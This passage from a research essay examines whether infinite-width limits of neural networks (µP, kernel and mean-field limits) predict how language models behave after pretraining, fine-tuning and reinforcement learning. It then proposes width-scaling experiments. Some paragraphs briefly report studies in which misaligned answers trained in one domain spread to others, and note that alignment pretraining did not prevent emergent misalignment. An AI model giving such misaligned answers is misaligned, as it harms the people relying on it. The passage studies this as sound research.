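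Most of these studies cannot isolate the effect of width. The Pythia models get deeper as well as wider, and their seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. The µP limit removes only the influence of the initial weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies the initial weights and the data order separately in models with 300 million parameters. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. These are rough estimates from five runs each, but if the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would have been 0.0105. A small disturbance from either source seems to be enough to produce most of the scatter. Different data orders might therefore make wide networks differ even after their initial weights have stopped mattering.

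### After pretraining

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it further, so predicting the assistant's behaviour also requires a theory of these later stages. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the model's output stays close to linear in the weights during fine-tuning on examples, as in the kernel limit.

The kernel in this case comes from the pretrained network instead of a random one, so it reflects what the network has learned. Suppose one fine-tuning example teaches the model to refuse a request for a poison recipe. Suppose also that the kernel is 1 between this request and itself, 0.8 between it and a request for instructions to make explosives, and 0.1 between it and a request for a cake recipe. A training step that raises the refusal score for the poison request by 1 then raises the score for the explosives request by 0.8 and the score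 for the cake request by 0.1. The effect of safety training on other requests would depend on similarities that pretraining had already fixed, so researchers could in principle calculate it before training starts.

If this is right, fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its existing features and creates few new ones, so the limits would matter for behaviour mainly through pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some support from an artificial setting in which each task has an aligned and a misaligned answer. Researchers trained a model to give aligned answers in every domain, then misaligned ones in a single domain. For harder tasks, the spread of misaligned answers to other domains seemed to depend on representations the model had built from misaligned answers in pretraining.

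Experiments with natural text support the same conclusion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the portrayal of AI in the pretraining text influenced how aligned the models were after further training. Adding positive text about AI near the end of pretraining worked about as well as spreading ten times as much over the whole run. But the method did not prevent emergent misalignment, and the models were far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

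The 100 BERT models show that fine-tuning is not always linear. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the networks that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss, with higher loss between them. In a linear model with the usual loss functions, the loss could not rise between two good solutions, because averaging their weights would give another good one. So no single linear approximation describes both groups, and in this case the missing nonlinearity coincides with the difference in behaviour.

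Reinforcement learning raises further problems. In this stage, a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Theorists have derived mean-field limits for some basic reinforcement learning methods with two-layer networks. Simon and colleagues list the extension to reinforcement learning as an open question for deep nonlinear networks. Nobody appears to have derived a limit for the reinforcement learning used to train large language models.

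The mean-field limit is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning because the model produces its own training data. The mean-field surface Ψ is an average over a fixed set of examples, but here the examples change whenever the model does. The model's attempts are also random, and widening the network does not remove this randomness. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a rewarded strategy on each attempt, there is a 37 per cent chance that it never tries it in 1,000 attempts. Two infinitely wide networks with identical features could therefore behave differently because only one of them happened to try the strategy.

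### Measurements that would count

A direct test would measure how a behaviour outside the training distribution varies with width under µP. Researchers would train networks of one depth at several widths, with 100 initializations at each width and the same data in the same order. The training data should fit two rules that give different outputs on new inputs. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of this kind with six types of network, in which some types learned the same rule in every run and others varied considerably.

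Testing networks on data that two rules fit equally well separates convergence from ability. On an addition task, wider networks may agree only because they are all good enough to succeed. When both rules fit the training data equally well, greater ability gives no reason to prefer either, but the limit still implies that all sufficiently wide networks respond to new inputs in the same way. With 100 runs, the share that follows one rule has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If that share moved from 60 per cent at width 256 to nearly 0 or 100 at width 8,192, the result would be strong evidence for the limit. If it stayed at 60 per cent, the result would show that the initial weights still determine the behaviour at practical widths. Repeating the experiment with fixed initial weights and different data orders would measure the variation due to data order, which the limit does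 not remove.

The other useful result would be to predict from the data, before training, which feature a network will learn. In the sentences that BERT learned from, shared words are a simple cue, while working out who visited whom also requires attention to word order. A researcher could measure how well each cue predicts the right answer, alone and together, and use the staircase theory to predict which one a network will learn first. After training, altering the activations that represent that cue would show whether the network relies on it, and testing the network on sentences where the cues conflict would show the effect on behaviour. The researcher should also record what the kernel limit and a simple count of correlations predict, because a correct prediction is evidence for the feature-learning limit only where it differs from theirs.
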